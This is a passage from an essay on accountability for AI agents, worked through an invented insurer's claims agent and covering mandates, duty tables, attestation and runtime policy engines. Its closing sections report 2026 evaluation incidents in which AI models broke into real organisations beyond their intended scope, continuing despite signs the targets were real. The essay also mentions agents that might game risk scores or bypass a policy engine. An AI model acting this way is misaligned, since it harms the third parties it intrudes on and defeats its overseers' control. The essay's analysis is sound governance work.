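Baum and colleagues rely on the legal philosopher R. A. Duff's principle that retrospective responsibility depends on prospective responsibility. What people must answer for after a harm depends on what they had a duty to guard against before it. The risk committee should therefore ask whether the agent's terms were adequate for someone in the head of claims' role, and whether the head of claims inspected the results often enough. If it asks instead whether the head of claims foresaw or controlled the payment for the water damage, the answer is no, and the responsibility gap reappears.

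On some accounts, the principal must answer even if she did nothing wrong. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2025), calls this "strict moral answerability". Being answerable means owing other people one's reasons, which is different from deserving their blame. On Kiener's account, a person is answerable for a harm if they caused it and had a prior duty to guard against that type of harm. In Williams's example, a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. He meets both conditions, so the child's parents can demand an explanation, though he might only be able to say that he did his best and could not have prevented it.

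Kiener supports this with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner, that a reason for doing something doesn't disappear when we fail to do it. A parent who had good reason to take the children to the beach today, but didn't, should take them tomorrow or at least apologise. The driver had good reason not to hit anyone. Now that he has hit and killed someone, explaining himself to the family is part of the next-best way to act on that reason, and dismissing the death as bad luck would show them disrespect. Kiener presents this as the best explanation of our reactions to such cases, not as a proof.

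The philosopher David Shoemaker disagrees. He thinks people are answerable only for what reflects their judgment, and the careful driver has no bad judgment to revise. He also argues that people are answerable only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against their conduct, which the driver in an unforeseeable accident did not have. Kiener replies that the driver had an earlier opportunity, when he could take precautions. This reply applies particularly well to AI agents, because nearly all of a principal's opportunities to take precautions come before the agent acts.

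Strict answerability gives the institution someone to question when there is no culprit, which is often what it needs. It doesn't identify the culprit Matthias thought was missing, and it leaves open who should pay. Unlike a company under strict liability, an answerable person can escape blame by showing that they took due care.

The outcome of the hearing depends on what went wrong. If the agent's terms were sensible and the gang used a new technique, the head of claims explains this and is not blamed. If nobody tested the limit, or nobody read the inspection reports, it is fair to blame the head of claims. If the agent paid claims of £6,000 despite its limit, the provider must answer for it, because the agent failed to follow its terms.

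More than one of these may be true of the same loss, and Kiener's condition can apply to many people. For an accident with a self-driving vehicle, he lists software engineers, testers, compliance officers, interface designers and users among those who played a part. He concludes that AI creates an abundance of responsibility. Baum and colleagues add that one person's responsibility doesn't reduce anyone else's. They regard deciding the order in which to question people as a practical problem that institutions can solve. The problem is serious even inside a single company, and chains of firms and agents make it worse.

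Baum and colleagues also consider whether their approach only shifts luck from one place to another. The head of claims no longer depends on luck in each payment, but does depend on whether the terms happened to anticipate this gang's method. Baum and colleagues accept this, but reply that the duty to answer holds however events turn out, and that those conducting the hearing can distinguish poor terms from terms that missed something nobody could reasonably have foreseen. This is sound in principle, but Kamin and Rachlinski's drawbridge experiment suggests that people who know about a loss find the distinction hard to make. Kiener's condition also requires a harm, so it gives the careless insurer no reason to question its head of claims after a lucky year.

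Baum and colleagues also worry that written terms and inspection records could create an illusion of control. An insurer might hold a review every month, file the minutes and change nothing. They think such a sham is easier to recognise if the terms state reasons, inspectors look for patterns across many actions, and the principal remains accountable however complete the paperwork is, but they admit that these measures can't prevent one. They also think that current agents don't meet their requirements, and that institutions should postpone high-risk uses until agents do. But *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) describes agents that already advise patients and draft legal documents.

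### The person nearest the machine

Assigning responsibility by role can do harm if the role carries little control. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Elish compared the human operator of an automated system to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator may take the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it, even though the operator had little control over what happened.

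At the invented insurer, this would probably be the Friday shift supervisor, who had an off switch and 2,000 claims to watch, or about 14 seconds per claim in an eight-hour day. Medsker and Virmani describe a similar danger for the annotators, moderators and junior operators whose labour keeps supposedly autonomous systems reliable. Companies hide this work when they market the systems, but the workers may still face liability.

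Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, studied how people divide blame between a human and a machine. In their first experiment, 786 Americans recruited online read about cars with a main driver and a standby who was supposed to correct the main driver's mistakes. Either driver could be a human or a machine. In one story, the main driver steered safely until the standby swerved into a pedestrian. In the other, the main driver headed for a pedestrian and the standby did nothing. Participants rated, out of 100, how blameworthy each driver was and how far each had caused the death. The two ratings did not differ significantly, so the researchers combined them.

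When only the standby driver made a mistake, people blamed human and machine standbys about equally, with scores of 87 and 84. When both drivers made a mistake, people blamed the machine less than the human. A machine that steered towards the pedestrian scored 57 if its standby was human, while the human who failed to correct it scored 73. The same mistake by the main driver scored 68 if the standby was another machine, so people blamed the main driver less when a human shared the blame.

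A second experiment, with 779 people, found the same pattern. A fully autonomous car or its manufacturer scored 76 for hitting a pedestrian, but 60 when a human was supposed to be monitoring the car. The person inside the fully autonomous car scored 33 despite having no part in the driving. In a third experiment, with 973 people, the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five, and the difference between humans and machines disappeared.

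This is not quite the situation Elish described, because these were short stories about cars and the human standby could have prevented the death. The passenger's case, with a score of 33, is closer. Awad and colleagues also cite a real crash in May 2016, in which neither Tesla's Autopilot nor the driver braked for a lorry crossing the road. Investigators found no evidence for rumours that the driver, who died, had been watching a Harry Potter film.

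If people judge claims agents the same way, adding a human reviewer could reduce the pressure on the provider to fix its agent, even if the reviewer never catches any fraud.

### Names for the claims agent

The hypothetical insurer can avoid some of these problems by dividing responsibilities before it switches the agent on, as British regulators expect banks to do with their senior managers' duties. A real document assigning them would put a person's name beside each job title.

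| Person | Duty | Power needed | Deputy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of claims | Keep fraud and wrongful refusals within levels the board has accepted; review the agent's terms every month | Lower the limit, buy new checks or suspend the agent without asking the board | Deputy head of claims |
| Supervisor on each shift | Watch the day's totals and respond to alarms | Stop all payments at once, with no penalty for a false alarm | Next supervisor on the rota |
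| Head of fraud | Try new kinds of fraud on the agent every month and report what gets through | See all the agent's records; send any type of claim to an employee | Senior fraud analyst |
| Provider's product manager | Make sure the agent obeys its terms; warn the insurer before changing it | Delay or withdraw a version | Lead engineer |
| Chief executive | Give the insurer's staff the time and money their duties require; hold the provider to its contract | Change budgets, appointments and suppliers | Finance director |

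The head of claims answers for the arrangement as a whole, so the committee knows whom to call first. Suppose the committee learns, after the hypothetical Friday, that the head of fraud had warned in May that reused photographs were getting through. If the head of claims still left the limit at £5,000, they would need a very good explanation. If the head of fraud never ran the test, the committee should call them next. The supervisor probably has a sound excuse, because the frauds set off no alarm.

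The same table could be worthless. The head of claims might need the sales director's consent to suspend the agent, and a sales director with a target for fast settlements has a reason to refuse. A supervisor told to "review all payments" cannot do so in 14 seconds per claim. The head of claims might be on holiday that Friday, with a deputy who doesn't have the password. Or the document might name an "AI governance group" of twelve people, each of whom can assume that another was watching. One simple test is to ask the named person to stop the agent on an ordinary working day and time how long it takes.

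People who name someone as responsible without giving them the power to act are answerable for that choice. *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* (2023) studies this mathematically, using trees of possible moves by people or institutions. When nobody is responsible for an outcome, someone may still be responsible for that gap. If nobody is, someone may be responsible for this second gap, and so on. The paper shows that in any such game the gaps eventually run out. A first gap often means that managers assigned tasks badly, and a second that leaders never gave those managers a workable role. At the invented insurer, the chief executive would have to explain why the person named to stop the agent had no way of stopping it.

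## When several firms and agents share in one action

The invented insurer's table of duties had one row for the provider. If the provider had built the claims agent on a larger company's language model and connected it to another firm's service for estimating damage, each of the 40 fraudulent payments would have depended on four companies. Each could say, perhaps truthfully, that another should have prevented the payment.

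So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the results. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands" in 1980. Nissenbaum's 1996 study found the same problem in computing, where different teams and companies write the parts of one system.

The companies in an AI supply chain also know different things. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), a legal study funded by Microsoft, describes a typical chain. The developer of a model knows its limitations but not how customers will use it. Firms in the middle adapt it to an industry, often with less technical skill. The deployer understands its own use of the system best but may not know the model's faults. In the invented case, the model's developer might know that the model often misses edited photographs, and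 the insurer might know that fraudsters favour water damage claims, but neither would know both.

Reed and colleagues give three reasons why a deployer may not learn of a risk. A supplier may keep it confidential, may not know about it, or may have made a component that is safe until somebody combines it with another. A contract can help with confidentiality. Finding risks that arise from combining components requires tests of the assembled system, which the provider can run only if it knows how the insurer will use the agent.

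### A theorem about dividing responsibility

In *The Accountability Horizon*, Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) offer a proof that responsibility sometimes cannot be divided at all. They model people and AI agents as a network, with an arrow wherever one party's output influences another. The theorem concerns loops that contain at least one person and one AI agent. At the invented insurer, a three-party loop would form if a fraud-scoring agent advised the claims agent, an employee reviewed the claims agent's payments, and the employee's corrections changed the next fraud scores.

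They then set four conditions (axioms) for a fair division of responsibility:

- **Attributability:** only parties who made a causal difference to an outcome bear any responsibility for it.
- **Foreseeability:** a party's share cannot exceed the probability it could have given to the outcome, based on what it did and knew.
- **Non-vacuity:** at least one party's share is above some minimum.
- **Completeness:** the shares add up to 100%.

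The theorem uses only two of the model's four measures of autonomy. Executive autonomy is how often an agent acts outside the range its supervisor would approve. Epistemic autonomy is how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. Each runs from 0 to 1, and multiplying them gives "compound autonomy". An agent that scores 0.9 and 0.8 has a compound autonomy of 0.72. The theorem uses *Λ*, the lowest compound autonomy among the AI agents in such loops.

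The proof considers outcomes that only the members of a loop can affect. By the first axiom, only those members can be responsible. To foresee the outcome, each must predict what the AI agents will do, and Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that this limits the probability anyone can give it to 1 − *Λ*. By the second axiom, nobody's share can be larger than that, so *n* members can bear at most *n*(1 − *Λ*) between them. Completeness requires a total of 1, which is impossible when

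*Λ* > 1 − 1/*n*,

where *n* is the number of members in the smallest such loop. This threshold is the Accountability Horizon. The third axiom isn't needed for the contradiction.

For the insurer's loop of three, the threshold is about 0.667. If *Λ* is 0.72, each member can bear at most 28% of the responsibility and all three at most 84%, leaving 16% that nobody may bear. Tibebu and Shemtaga's example is an imaginary trading firm with a *Λ* of 0.621, whose smallest loop also has three members. Those members could together bear up to 113.7%, enough to cover all the responsibility, but raising *Λ* to 0.70 would cut the total to 90%. A firm could avoid the problem by removing the loop, for example by preventing its agents from adapting to reviewers' responses within the same round of decisions.

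The paper also reports tests on 3,000 randomly generated networks. Every network above the threshold had a shortfall, and none below it did. But the program calculated the shortfall as 1 − *n*(1 − *Λ*), which is positive exactly when *Λ* is above the threshold, so this result was almost guaranteed. Tibebu and Shemtaga did not measure autonomy in any working system, and they say the tests check only the model's internal consistency.

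The proof has a gap, because knowing little about an outcome doesn't make it improbable. Someone who knows nothing about a coin toss still gives heads a 50% chance, but at a *Λ* of 1 the paper's limit would be zero. A calculation in the appendix includes the outcome's ordinary probability, but the final limit leaves it out. The threshold therefore doesn't follow from the stated assumptions.

The conclusion might still hold for rare outcomes, but the second axiom is a problem in those cases even without AI. Under that axiom, a drunk driver who had a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing someone could bear at most 0.1% of the responsibility for the death. The model also allows AI agents to bear shares of responsibility. In a loop of one person and two agents, a division that met all four axioms could assign most of the responsibility to software, which cannot pay anyone.

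### Whether the theorem reaches duties set in advance

The first two axioms make responsibility depend on what each party caused and could predict. The head of claims' duty to set sensible limits and monitor results does not depend on either, because the board assigned it before the agent made any payments. The head of claims can answer fully for that duty, and the head of fraud can answer fully for the monthly tests, because the two duties are not shares of one total.

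The theorem also doesn't apply to strict liability, because strict liability doesn't require a company to have foreseen the harm. A claimant normally has to show that the company's product or activity caused the harm, but not which employee made the difference.

Tibebu and Shemtaga partly accept this. They note that an institution can keep highly autonomous agents and still allocate all the responsibility if it names one human overseer and gives up the first two axioms. This is a serious drawback if the aim is to assign blame, because the overseer might become Elish's moral crumple zone. It is a much smaller drawback if the overseer only has to explain how they used powers they really had. Tibebu and Shemtaga also find that the impossibility result no longer holds if it is enough for the group as a whole to have caused the outcome.

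Even if the theorem were repaired, the insurer could therefore still name people as accountable in advance. The repaired theorem would be a reason to doubt any later calculation that the provider was 30% responsible and the head of claims 20%.

### How well anyone can trace the fault afterwards

Naming people in advance would matter less if investigators could reliably find the fault later. The Who&When benchmark, from 2025, tests whether software can do this for teams of AI agents, using 184 records of failed tasks. A tool must name the agent responsible and the decisive step, meaning the earliest error whose correction would have made the task succeed. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) reports that the best original methods found the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2%.

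Newer tools do better, but are still unreliable. *AgentSoV* (2026) reports finding the exact step in 37.5% of failures on one test and 39.3% on another. On a third, where several faults could interact, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found the exact set of faults 8.3% of the time, slightly less often than random guessing (9.0%), compared with 46.8% for AgentSoV. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) tested a method on Who&When and on 1,140 longer records averaging 156 steps. The method beat the most accurate earlier methods by only about 2 to 3%, though it processed at least 66% less text.

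Much of the difficulty in tracing failures seems to come from the number of agents. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) left single-agent failures out of its tests because tools already trace nearly all of them. Those failures came from Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark that researchers made by planting one error in each of thousands of successful runs (*ReCast*, 2026). The tools may not do as well on real failures, which don't come with a single planted error.

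A failure may also have no single culprit. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that several steps can each fit the definition of a decisive error, and that Who&When picks the earliest by convention. People who label these failures often disagree, according to *Who Broke the System?* (2026). *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that attribution depends on what the observer thinks the agents should have done. Assigning duties in advance would settle at least some of these disagreements.

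Du and Chen's system, Audita, registers each party's duties beforehand and keeps a tamper-evident log of the messages between them. After a failure, it sets aside messages that had no effect on the outcome, then reruns the incident without the suspect ones to see whether the harm would still have happened. It reports separately whether each party had a duty, whether it broke that duty, and whether the breach made a difference. If two agents each sent an order that was enough to trigger a bad payment, each receives a responsibility score of one half. A tool that removed only one order at a time would clear both agents, because the other order would still have triggered the payment.

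Du and Chen tested Audita on teams of AI agents solving school maths problems, in which three "solvers" proposed answers and an "aggregator" combined them. In 138 of 145 failures, a solver and the aggregator were jointly responsible. Audita's average error in assigning responsibility was 0.159, against 0.589 for a language model asked to name the agent responsible. This comparison favours Audita, because Du and Chen defined the correct answers using the same theory of responsibility as Audita. On Who&When, whose recorded runs cannot be repeated, a reduced version of Audita found the right agent only 40.8% of the time, no better than language models did.

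In 300 simulated accidents with no culprit, Audita named nobody, while language models always named somebody, even though their instructions allowed them to answer "none". Another 74 simulated accidents happened because nobody ordered a machine to stop before a worker approached it. Language models named an innocent party in 67–100% of runs when the list of suspects omitted whoever should have given the order. When Du and Chen changed the duties but not the facts, the verdict on who was culpable changed in 69.8% of incidents. So if the invented companies hadn't agreed their duties before the Friday, they could expect to argue about them afterwards, when each would know which version of the duties cleared it.

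### When every agent follows its rules

Some harms involve no faulty step. De la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026), in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, simulated 200 automated components that decide on loans. The researchers work at the bank Santander's AI lab, though they don't claim that the bank uses such a system. Their applicants belonged to two equally creditworthy groups, but one group had short credit histories, which made estimates of its creditworthiness less certain. Each component reduced an applicant's score according to this uncertainty:

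score = estimated creditworthiness − caution × uncertainty

Two applicants with the same estimate of 0.5 but uncertainties of 0.30 and 0.65 would score 0.41 and 0.305 if caution were 0.3, roughly its starting level. A component with a cut-off between those scores would approve one and refuse the other. It would still pass its own fairness check, which required only that it treat applicants with equal scores equally.

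A shared signal about losses then made all the components more cautious. The gap between the groups' approval rates grew from 5 to 41 percentage points, although no component broke its rule. In a second version, a monitor tracked the overall gap, restricted some components when the gap passed 5 points, and applied a correction. The gap then stayed at 5.2 points.

The simulation shows that this kind of failure is possible, but not how common it is. The components were simple formulas, the monitor could measure the gap perfectly, and the researchers did not measure what the restrictions would cost a bank.

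An investigator looking for the decisive error would find 200 components that had each passed their checks. Audita wouldn't help either, because it doesn't cover harms that build up gradually rather than happening at a definite moment. Someone needs a duty to monitor the components as a group, and De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues would hold a chief risk officer or risk committee accountable for doing so.

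That works inside one bank, but if the 200 components belonged to 20 banks, no bank's risk officer could see the whole gap. The duty would then have to fall on a regulator or another body with data from all of them. This concern is realistic because Reed and colleagues warn that agents at different firms may converge on the same strategy if they rely on similar models and data, even if the firms never agree to.

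### Who answers to the customer, and who pays

Suppose a family submits an honest £4,000 roof claim to its insurer, the only firm involved that it knows of. The estimation service values the damage at £900, and the claims agent treats the difference as a sign of fraud and refuses the claim.

One remedy is to make the insurer the lead party, answerable to outsiders for the whole chain. Reed and colleagues favour this for regulated companies, because such a company governs the service in which the AI acts, even though it cannot control every action. The family then knows whom to ask, and the insurer cannot send them to three suppliers in turn. But the insurer may have to answer for a fault it could not have known about. It may also prefer to monitor less carefully, since monitoring produces evidence that it knew of a problem.

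Joint and several liability covers compensation when several parties are liable for one indivisible harm. The victim can recover the full amount from any of them, and the one that pays can usually seek contributions from the others. If the insurer, the provider and the estimation service were all liable, the family could collect £4,000 from the insurer, which might later recover £1,500 from each of the other two. If the estimation service had gone bankrupt, the remaining companies would bear its share, and the family would still receive the full amount.

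Tibebu and Shemtaga cite this rule in support of their completeness axiom, but the rule doesn't require the shares to add up to 100%, because each party owes the victim the whole sum. The rule is hard on a company that contributed little but is the only one with money. It doesn't give anyone a duty to explain what happened or to watch for the next failure, and it helps only after the victim has established that the parties are liable.

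Contracts can assign duties to the firm that has the relevant knowledge. The insurer could require the provider to disclose known faults, warn it before changing the model, and repay losses that result from a breach. British financial rules already require firms to secure disclosure, cooperation and access to data from companies they outsource important work to. But Reed and colleagues expect AI suppliers to resist such promises, because an agent's unwanted actions are so hard to predict. A buyer also has to know what to ask for, and a small insurer has little bargaining power over a large AI company. A contract between the insurer and the provider also cannot normally take away the family's rights, since the family never signed it.

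Regulators could instead place duties on suppliers directly. Reed and colleagues support extending regulation to the supply chain but warn that foreign governments may object and that a supplier could face contradictory rules from different countries.

These remedies solve different problems, so the invented insurer could combine them. It would answer to the family and the regulator for the whole service, and name one person to watch the pattern of refusals across all the agents. Its contracts would require suppliers to share what they know and would specify how the companies divide the cost. Joint and several liability would protect the family if the insurer couldn't pay, as long as another company in the chain was also liable.

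## What must be settled before the system may act

The companies behind the hypothetical claims agent can't divide responsibility sensibly until they agree on what the agent may do. The insurer could leave much of this unsaid with a new employee, who would pick up the firm's priorities from colleagues. A manager could also ask the employee why a rule matters and correct a wrong answer. Baum and colleagues point out that an AI agent has no such background, and that correcting it in conversation may not change how it behaves later. The insurer therefore has to write down its priorities before the agent starts work.

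The resulting document is the mandate. Baum and colleagues list four kinds of content for what they call a "normative agenda": the purposes of the work, the limits of the agent's authority, the considerations it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case, and the triggers for handing over to a person. A usable mandate also needs an end date and the names of the people who can stop the agent.

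### A mandate for the claims agent

The invented insurer's mandate might contain these terms, with names added to the job titles:

| Part | Terms |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Pay valid home claims promptly and in full. If speed and accuracy conflict, put accuracy first. |
| Limits of authority | Pay at most £5,000 per claim, and only into an account in the policyholder's name. Refuse a claim only under a policy term that the refusal letter quotes. Never alter a policy. |
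| Considerations | A family without water, heating or a secure front door needs a decision the same day. A missing receipt is a reason to ask for one. A photograph from another claim counts against payment, unless both claims describe the same event. |
| Handover to an employee | The claim is the household's third in a year; the agent cannot tell which policy term applies; or more than five claims in a day share a photograph, a builder or a bank account. |
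| Duration | 90 days, or until the provider changes the model, if that comes sooner. |
| Power to stop | The shift supervisor and the head of claims can each stop all payments. Payments also stop automatically if the fraud check fails. |
| Who answers | The head of claims, even for a loss that was nobody's fault. |

The limits are the easiest part to enforce, because the payment system can reject any payment over £5,000, whatever the agent has concluded. The purpose is easy to write but also easy to undermine, since the sentence about accuracy may have little effect if the provider trained the agent to close as many claims as possible.

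The considerations are harder to specify. A reused photograph usually suggests fraud, but if a landlord and a tenant both photograph the same wet ceiling, the match supports both claims. Baum and colleagues take this to be normal in practical reasoning, where one more fact can reverse a conclusion, so they don't expect any list of rules to be complete. They want the agent to respond to long-term commitments as well as to the facts of each case. Their example is a self-driving car that handles every junction and pedestrian well but ignores its passenger's plan to arrive safely rather than quickly.

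Handover triggers can cover patterns across claims as well as single claims. If the 40 frauds on the invented Friday had all shared one photograph, and the software had recognised it, the agent would have paid at most the first five (£15,000) and handed over the rest. At the end date, somebody must decide whether the agent should continue. That date comes earlier if the provider changes the model, because the insurer tested the agent with the old one.

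### Setting the terms, running the agent and inspecting the results

Baum and colleagues expect the first version of a mandate to be incomplete, so they describe a repeating cycle with three phases. In the specification phase, the principal writes the terms and can test them on simulated cases. In the runtime phase, the agent works within those terms. In the inspection phase, the principal reviews what the agent did, consults people it affected, and revises the terms.

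The mandate by itself only records what the insurer wants, so something has to make the agent follow it during the runtime phase. Training can make the agent more inclined to do so. Its developers can also build in restrictions, for example by limiting which tools it can use, and the insurer can add controls outside the agent, such as the payment system's £5,000 limit.

Inspection can reveal commitments that nobody thought to write down. Suppose that after a month, the head of claims notices that people in flats wait twice as long as people in houses, because neighbours often photograph the same leak and share a builder. No single delay looked wrong, and the insurer had never said that the two groups should wait equally long. It now decides that they should, and stops counting matches between claims from the same building. Inspection also turns up cases where the mandate didn't settle which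 of two considerations should take priority, and it gives policyholders a chance to object.

The cycle can run at several speeds. A supervisor might look at a sample of payments every evening, the head of claims might look for patterns every month, and the board might reconsider the whole mandate when the insurer starts selling a new kind of policy. Baum and colleagues add that the records must be readable in bulk, since nobody can read a million separate justifications. They also say that a revision must reach the agent before the next inspection, or the managers will be judging its behaviour under the old terms.

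The agent's software can also misapply sound terms. If it treated "a missing receipt is a reason to ask for one" as grounds for automatic refusal, the provider would be accountable for the error, as it would be for a payment above the limit.

### Certifying the facts behind a payment

A mandate sets general terms, but the insurer also needs a way to apply them to a particular payment before the money leaves. In June 2026, *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposed a method based on how institutions already control powerful professionals. It gives the example of a doctor, who needs a verified patient record, a check for dangerous drug interactions and a valid licence to prescribe a controlled drug. Each comes from a separate authority, and nobody monitors the doctor's thoughts. The paper calls the equivalent for AI agents "institutional attestation". The agent can plan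 freely but has no power of its own to carry out a high-risk action.

Suppose a policyholder in the invented case submits an ordinary claim of £1,800 for a burst pipe. It would go through four steps:

1. **Declaring the intent.** The agent tells a central control system that it wants to make this payment. The control system issues a random identifier for the request and lists the certificates it requires.
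2. **Collecting the evidence.** The policy register certifies that the cover was in force, the bank that the account belongs to the policyholder, a photo archive that the pictures don't appear in earlier claims, and the estimation service that £1,800 is a plausible cost. Each signs its certificate with a digital key that the agent doesn't hold. The identifier and an expiry time are part of what it signs.
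3. **Checking it.** The control system confirms that the signatures are genuine, that every identifier matches, and that no certificate is missing or out of date. It then applies a fixed rule to the certified facts. Unless the facts satisfy the rule, it refuses.
4. **Acting.** The control system makes the payment itself, or gives the agent a narrow permission to do so. It adds the decision to a tamper-evident log.

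The identifier ties the evidence to one transaction. The agent can't reuse a certificate from an honest claim to support a doubtful one, because changing the identifier would invalidate the signature. A completed action can also produce a signed receipt that a later action requires. For example, the insurer could require a receipt for an emergency repair before the agent pays for redecorating.

This would probably have stopped many of the 40 frauds if the archive could recognise an edited copy of a photograph. But a signature proves only who issued a certificate. If the archive is wrong, the control system will approve a fraudulent claim with four valid signatures. Salfeld-Nebgen accepts this. Salfeld-Nebgen also accepts that a fact can change between the check and the payment, although a short expiry time limits that risk.

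The fixed rule is also less flexible than the mandate. The landlord and tenant with the same wet ceiling would both fail the photograph check unless the insurer had written an exception for them. Baum and colleagues would object to a system that reduced every consideration to such a rule. The insurer can reduce the problem by sending claims that fail the check to an employee instead of refusing them.

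Salfeld-Nebgen built a working prototype but reports no measurements of its speed, cost or error rate. He warns that the method may cost too much for routine actions. If the insurer handles 2,000 claims a day and each needs four certificates, it would need 8,000 certificates daily, so it might require them only for claims above £1,000.

### Judging a payment by the steps before it

Suppose a landlord claims £4,600 for a damaged ceiling. The estimation service values the damage at £2,900. The agent rewrites the description and gets a second estimate of £3,100, then rewrites it again and gets £4,700. It submits only the last certificate. The control system approves the payment because the cover is in force, the account is correct and the photographs are new.

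Each of those steps was permissible by itself, but the sequence was a problem. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) builds its proposal around such cases. Its simplest example is an agent that reads a confidential database and then emails someone outside the company. An ordinary permission system can allow or forbid each action, but it usually can't forbid the email only when the agent has read the database first. Telling the agent not to leak data makes a leak less likely but doesn't rule one out.

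Kaptein and colleagues would put a "policy engine" between the agent and its tools. Before each step, the engine considers which agent is acting, what it has done so far on the task, what it proposes to do next, and a shared record of what the organisation's other agents have done. Each policy turns this information into a number from 0 to 1, intended as the probability that the next step would break that policy. The same information must always give the same number, so that an auditor can reproduce the decision later. If the numbers are *π*₁, *π*₂ and so on, the engine combines them into

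*v* = 1 − (1 − *π*₁)(1 − *π*₂)…

This number equals the probability that the step breaks at least one policy only if the policies' risks are independent, which they often aren't. The engine then lets the step proceed, pauses it for a person to review, or blocks it and ends the task.

For the landlord's claim, a policy on repeated estimates might return 0.5 and a policy on amounts near the limit 0.2. The combined score is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6. If the insurer pauses anything above 0.3, an employee will see all three estimates and can decide which one to believe. The agent may have had a good reason to ask again, such as a mistake in its first description. The burst pipe claim, with one estimate and a modest amount, might score 0.05 and proceed without a pause.

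The shared record could also help with the frauds. Once a photograph had been used in one claim, a policy could raise the score of every later claim that used it, even those handled by a different agent.

The scores need more work before anyone should treat them as probabilities. Kaptein and Khan work for Kyvvu, a company that is developing such an engine. Kaptein and colleagues say that the engine's current scores indicate how serious a concern is, and that nobody has calibrated them against real violations. Their paper contains no experiments. Twenty policies that each returned 0.05 would give a combined score of 0.64, enough to pause a claim that no single policy rated as suspicious. Kaptein and colleagues recommend running new policies without enforcement at first, to see how many legitimate tasks they would interrupt.

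An agent with a long memory might also learn which sequences keep its score low, and an agent that can write and run its own code might bypass the engine. If the engine breaks down, the insurer must choose between stopping all payments and letting the agent continue without checks. For controls that regulators require, Kaptein and colleagues think stopping is the only acceptable default.

The insurer could reasonably use both methods. Certificates establish facts that the agent's own history doesn't contain, such as who owns a bank account, while policies on sequences can catch behaviour that no outside certifier sees. Neither method helps if the insurer has misunderstood the system the agent is running in, and several AI developers made that mistake in 2026.

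### When tests reached real systems

AI developers measure how dangerous a model could be by asking it to attack imitation computer systems. In 2026, models under test at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta reached real organisations instead. These tests used unreleased models or models with reduced safeguards, so they differ from ordinary business use. But in each test, people gave an agent a task and relied on a boundary to contain it, much as the insurer does.

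Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, describes a task in which the company's Claude models had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Their instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access but set no limits on where they could search. A configuration error had left the environment connected to the internet, although Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that built it, both believed it was closed.

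Anthropic could stop the tests, and did so on 23 July, the day it began searching its old records. It first found three incidents, the earliest from April, and later found a fourth from January that the first search had missed. Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a person with a live alarm would have had plenty of time to intervene. The first two affected organisations Anthropic reached hadn't noticed anything either. Although two firms had contributed to the error, Anthropic said it would approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible.

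In September, Anthropic restarted the models partway through their recorded runs and changed the information they saw, to investigate whether a clear statement of scope would have helped. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Stronger hints that the target was real made little difference to what Claude Mythos 5 did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

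An internal research model had stopped on its own after concluding that its target was real. Anthropic initially found this encouraging, but when it reran the model from earlier points, the model usually continued. Anthropic also withdrew its July suggestion that the models had simply believed they were in a simulation, and concluded that they had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured continuing. So the written scope is worth having, but an institution shouldn't let the agent judge whether it applies.

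The January incident suggests that a mandate should also give an agent a legitimate way to give up its task. A version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. The claims agent can give up on any claim by handing it to an employee.

In the Hugging Face intrusion, by contrast, OpenAI had set a boundary and its agents got past it. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. Raftari's comparative study *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) describes the warnings, drawing on OpenAI's longer technical report. An internal team noticed forbidden internet access in May, and monitoring picked up suspicious activity on 27 June, but staff did not stop the evaluation. After a later outage, they removed the compromised system but resumed testing before connecting the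 earlier signs. The agents reached Hugging Face in July. People at OpenAI could have stopped the tests, but no agreed threshold required them to.

Google's tests, which Irregular ran in May, also used a supposedly closed environment that had an unintended internet connection. Raftari, citing press reports, writes that a Google executive said Gemini had believed the three organisations it accessed were within the scope of its test. Google says the model stopped in all three cases, but it stopped only after gaining access. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that Meta also disclosed that a model had reached a real organisation during an evaluation.

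At Anthropic and Google, the people in charge relied on a false belief about the environment. The invented insurer could make a similar mistake if its mandate relied on the photograph check after an engineer had switched it off in March. Stating in the mandate that the check is active doesn't ensure that it is, so somebody has to test it regularly, for example by submitting a claim with a photograph that it ought to reject.

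Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) requires the company and its outside testers to verify the network connection before every evaluation, confirm that each exercise has a solution, and state which targets and actions are within scope. They should phrase a boundary as an instruction ("You should not access the internet") rather than as a description of the environment, which might be wrong. A live monitor that has been given the scope must alert a person and end any run that violates it.

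### A signed record of what the agent may do

Raftari proposes requiring an "autonomy authorization record" before any high-risk test starts. It would list the objective, model and version, evaluator, approved targets, available tools and credentials, network routes, time and computing budget, monitoring, stopping conditions, and people responsible. The record resembles a mandate but has no equivalent of a mandate's considerations. Such a record suits a test with a few approved targets better than a claims agent, which must deal with whatever 2,000 households send it.

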